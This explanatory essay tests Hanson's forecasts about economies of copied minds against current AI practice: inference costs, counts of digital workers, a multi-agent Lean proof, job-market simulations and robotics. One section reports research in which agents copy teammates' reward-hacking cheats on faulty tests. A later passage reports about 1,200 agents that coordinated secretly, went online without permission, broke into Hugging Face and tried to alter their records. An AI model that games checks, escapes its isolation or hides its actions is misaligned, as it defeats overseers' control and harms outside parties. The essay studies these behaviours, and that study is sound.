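Nobody can observe an economy of emulations yet, but companies already copy designed AI on a huge scale. Their experience is relevant to predictions that follow from copying itself, such as cheap labor, teams of copies and shared reputations. It offers little evidence about love or social rank among copies.

### How one model serves hundreds of people at once

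A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce a token, a chip reads all the model's weights from memory and does about two arithmetic operations with each one. When the chip serves a single user, the reading takes much longer than the arithmetic. Engineers therefore group many users' requests into a batch, so the chip reads the weights once and uses them for every request in the batch.

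Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, in which the model fits on one chip and conversations are short:

time per token = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

Here N is the number of weights and p is the size of each in bytes. B is how many bytes the chip reads per second, C is how many operations it does per second, and b is the number of requests in the batch.

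Suppose a model has 8 billion weights of two bytes each, and runs on a chip that reads 3.3 trillion bytes and does 10^15 operations a second, roughly like an H100. For each token, reading the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one person's request takes 0.016 milliseconds. Because one reading of the weights can serve many requests, the chip can serve about 300 people as quickly as one, giving each about 200 tokens a second. If the chip rents for $2.74 an hour, each person costs less than a cent an hour. Larger models and longer conversations raise the cost.

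Below that limit, extra copies cost almost nothing, whereas two copies of Hanson's lawyer would cost about twice as much as one. Emulations might not share this saving, because they would store what they learn in their own connections. Once two copies had different experiences, their data would differ, so a single reading of it could no longer serve both.

Faster replies cost more. Engineers can speed up a model by splitting it among several chips, but the chips then have to wait for one another's results. Erdil shows that beyond a certain number of chips, adding more makes the model slower.

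Costs rise well before that limit. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B200* reports that, in tests of one Nvidia chip, a million tokens cost about 7 cents when each user received 30 tokens a second, and 30 cents at 200 tokens a second. Running a copy almost seven times as fast therefore costs about four times as much per token, or about 28 times as much per hour. Shulman and Bostrom warned that cost would eventually rise faster than speed, and current language models fit that warning better than Hanson's expectation that hourly cost would rise only in proportion to speed.

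### How many copies the chips could run

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had enough hardware in October 2025 to run about 7 million "digital workers". The figure covers only tasks that OpenAI's models could already do, so these workers could not have replaced 7 million employees. The estimate divides about 19 trillion GPT-5 tokens a day by the number of tokens that equal one person's working day, and it depends heavily on how one makes that conversion.

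| What counts as one worker | Number of workers |
|---|---|
| The computing power of a human brain, at 10^15 operations a second | About 100,000 |
| The 800,000 to 8 million tokens GPT-5 needs for eight hours of human software work | 2.4 million to 24 million |
| The 240,000 tokens that match eight hours of human thought | 80 million |

Epoch AI combined the two token-based methods and estimated 7 million, with a 90 percent range of 400,000 to about 300 million. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method for AI research and calculated that one leading developer could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models. Leading developers now employ thousands of researchers.

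Epoch AI separately estimated that the AI chips running worldwide at the end of 2025 were equivalent to 12 million to 16 million H100s. OpenAI's 7 million AI workers would have used the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s. At the same ratio, all the world's AI chips could have run roughly 175 million to 230 million AI workers if none were used for training. That would be a large addition to the world's workforce of more than 3 billion people, but far too small to replace it.

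*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* tries to count digital minds rather than workers. In its middle scenarios, 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the world's AI computing power could support between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions of them by 2030. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about whether a digital mind needs as much computing power as a small language model or as much as a human brain.

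### A mathematical proof by dozens of agents

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents worked together to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, but he left out steps that any expert could fill in. The agents had to write out every step in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof.

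Anthropic reports that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of which theorems depend on which others. An agent could pick an unproved statement from the map, prove it and share the proof with the others. The team finished in 11 days with 13 million lines of code and about 29,500 theorems.

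People stated the goal in one line and occasionally advised the agents on priorities. Agents usually checked that a statement was true before others tried to prove it, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* credits this with catching several false statements early. On the third day, one agent found an error in another's reasoning about a series of fractions, and the second agent dropped its planned proof. One agent had expected another step to take days, but on the fourth day a different agent noticed that the step relied on a theorem that was expected to take months.

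The agents wrote about 6 billion tokens. That equals 750 to 7,500 working days, or roughly 3 to 30 years of one person's work, under Epoch AI's conversion for software work. The writing would cost $240,000 at $40 per million tokens, the price of Anthropic's later Fable 5.2 model, plus a charge for everything the agents read. One mathematician has a five-year grant to do the same job. He thinks the result reveals nothing about mathematics but a great deal about what computer-checked proofs can now do, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

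Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that a team of 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents later repeated the work in 30 hours. This was almost nine times as fast as the first run, with at least ten times as many agents. The model was also newer and faster, so the extra copies explain only part of the speedup.

These projects support Hanson's idea of a designer who splits into copies to work out the parts of a large system. They give less support to his view that short-lived copies save money because they need no hardware for rest. AI agents never rest, and each new one needs a briefing. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that, in tests, teams of agents typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks.

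A team of agents can still be cheap. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into working software. The compiler cost $20,000, or 20 cents a line, and could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

### How cheating spreads among agents

Copies that share their work can also share bad habits. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Writing code just to pass the faulty test counted as cheating.

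Agents in a team could open a file showing what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model that Vaid used for most of the experiments. The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from teammates, because it worked alone | 7 percent |
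| Only honest work by teammates | 4 percent |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94 percent |
| An accepted cheat that an audit had later reversed | 68 percent |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34 percent |

Rejection may have failed to stop the cheating because the file still showed agents how to do it. Vaid also found that agents seemed to treat acceptance as permission. One sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat.

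Vaid then built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbors. One agent in each network always cheated, and 64 always submitted honest code. Among the rest, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one. The share that cheated on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds when the honest agents gave no warnings, but ended at 12 percent when they did. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

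Warnings worked best before the system had labeled a cheat as accepted. In teams with one cheater and no such labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. Once the system had applied the label, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

The count of 20,111 agents makes the evidence look broader than it is, because an agent that worked for several rounds is counted once for each round. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Results also varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so how the models rank may depend on the setting.

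One experiment is relevant to Shulman's idea of keeping workers loyal by regularly replacing them with fresh copies. After seeing a cheat accepted on one problem, 70 percent of agents cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated if the first agent had seen a cheat accepted, and 32 percent if it had not. Replacing the agent removed most of the increase in cheating, as Shulman's argument predicts, but it would also lose any useful lesson that the notes left out.

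### Why workers from one source share faults

Copies can share a fault even if they never communicate, because they start with the same weights. If three unrelated checkers each miss 10 percent of errors, only 0.1 percent of errors would get past all three. But if the checkers are copies of one model, and half of its misses come from something it never learned, about 5 percent would get past all three, and adding a hundred more copies would hardly help.

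Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, warn that, for this reason, using AI to check AI can create false confidence. The Gradient Institute lists the same weakness among its main risks for groups of agents, along with the agents' tendency to reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently.

The Fermat project shows that copies can still usefully check each other's work. An agent that reads a statement for the first time may notice a slip that the agent that wrote it missed, even if both have the same weights. But the final result was trustworthy because Lean checked every step and did not share the model's blind spots. Bridge designs and legal contracts have no equivalent of Lean, so a firm that wants independent checks could use models from several developers. The differences between models in Vaid's experiments suggest that this would help.

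Copies can also cooperate against their operators' instructions. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete security tests in isolation from one another. Instead, the agents coordinated through an improvised message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The incident is stronger evidence for this kind of cooperation than for Shulman's superorganisms, whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group.

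### A simulated job market

Hanson expects copies of a few people to take most jobs. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built a simulated market that tests part of this idea. In each round, an AI agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve a skill. Clients cannot see an agent's skill, only its price and a reputation based on past work. Apart from some random variation, they choose the agent with the highest score:

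score = reputation^0.6 × (client's budget ÷ agent's price)^0.4

An agent that asks for half the client's budget can beat a rival that asks for all of it, unless the rival's reputation is at least 59 percent higher.

Agents that could do many jobs at once took much more of the work, because the best-known ones could accept every job they wanted. The effect was strongest when all jobs needed the same skill, with a Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality) of 0.70. With 64 types of job, it fell to 0.24 because agents could build reputations in different specialties. Chiu and colleagues used simple programs that acted at random, so these figures reflect the rules of the market more than any strategy.

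They then ran the market with eight language models and two simple fixed strategies. The most successful model, GPT-OSS-120B, won 15 percent of the market by bidding about 55 percent of clients' budgets. Its share was close to the limit, because each competitor could do at most 3 of the 16 jobs in a round, or about 19 percent. A real developer with enough chips would not face this limit.

When agents could see the previous round's winning prices, they undercut one another and trained less. That fits Hanson's prediction that competition drives pay down, but the simulation cannot show how far pay would fall because its agents have no running costs. The simulation also suggests a limit on his prediction that a few minds would do most jobs. The variety of jobs spread work among agents because each had to build skills and a reputation separately in every specialty. But a model that is good at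 everything from the start would lose less work to specialists.

### One control program in several bodies

A company can send a robot's control program to a new body as easily as any other file, but the program may not be able to control that body. The program takes in camera images, a written instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, and works out the next movement. To train one program for several kinds of robot, developers combine recordings of each kind doing tasks. The program can learn what a cup looks like from all the recordings, while also learning which commands close each robot's hand.

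Google DeepMind trained Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025) on a two-armed tabletop robot, a pair of industrial arms and a humanoid. Some skills it learned on one robot worked on the others. A new robot body still needs calibrated cameras, limits on how far and how hard its joints can move, and fast software to keep it steady. It usually also needs some demonstrations, especially if its hands are unlike any in the training data.

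A robot may need only a few demonstrations to learn a task. NVIDIA's GR00T 2 succeeds 95 percent of the time on selected robot tasks after five demonstrations, according to R&D World. General-purpose models are also improving at controlling robots. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6 percent for its predecessor and 29.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 also beat most systems built specifically to control robots.

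These scores are still low for a whole job. If a robot succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it will finish a 20-step job only 36 percent of the time. Simulations also leave out worn parts, poor lighting and people who get in the way. Hanson's picture of workers who rent a different body in each city therefore looks plausible for programs trained on many bodies, but only for simple tasks so far. An emulation would start out knowing how to use only its original human body.

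### Prices, revenue and the work that remains

Competition has already pushed the price of some AI work close to its running cost. Anyone can download Meta's Llama 3 models and sell access to them. Erdil found that companies doing so appeared to charge less than twice what it cost to rent the chips. Hanson's argument predicts this result when new sellers can freely enter a market.

Prices for the best models have not fallen in the same way. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens of output, four times the price that Epoch AI used for GPT-5 a year earlier. It may also cost more to run, so its profit margin can't be worked out from the price alone. Meanwhile, the price of reaching a given level of ability has been falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, according to research cited by Chan and colleagues.

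A lower price per token does not always make a task cheaper. Fable 5.2's tokens cost 20 percent less than its predecessor's, but R&D World reports that a task could cost twice as much. That means the newer model sometimes used two and a half times as many tokens.

AI is often far cheaper than a person for the same task. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that an hour's work fixing a program would cost $50 to $100 from an engineer and $1 to $10 from GPT-5. But the customer may also have to pay someone to check the result. If the engineer charges $75 and the AI $5, the customer saves 93 percent. If someone charging the engineer's rate spends half an hour checking the AI's work, the saving falls to 43 percent. Catalini and colleagues expect checking to become the main limit on growth as AI gets cheaper. Their argument is theoretical, but it helps explain why AI has advanced fastest in fields such as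 programming and formal mathematics, where computers can do much of the checking.

AI companies have quickly adopted AI for their own work. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that AI wrote over 80 percent of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Other employers will probably move more slowly, because AI companies have unusual expertise and strong reasons to use their own products.

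AI is still a small part of the wider economy. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026, less than 0.2 percent of world output. Revenue is an imperfect measure because customers may gain much more from AI than they pay for it, but Stanford's indicators of output and productivity also showed no clear effect.

Such a small share neither confirms nor refutes the long-run forecasts. If the industry's revenue doubled every year, it would take about nine years to match today's world output, and it would still be small by comparison for most of that time. In Hanson's model, wages rise until computers can do most jobs, so good pay today is not evidence against it. Slow adoption could mean that some essential work will always need people, or that firms need time to reorganize and find cheaper ways of checking results.

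Better evidence would come from an occupation in which AI can do the whole job, including checking the work. Hanson and Restrepo both expect pay there to match the cost of the computing that would replace a worker, but Hanson expects that cost to keep falling, while Restrepo expects rising chip rents to prevent this. Chip rental prices could therefore help show whose forecast is right, but only once AI can do such whole jobs.
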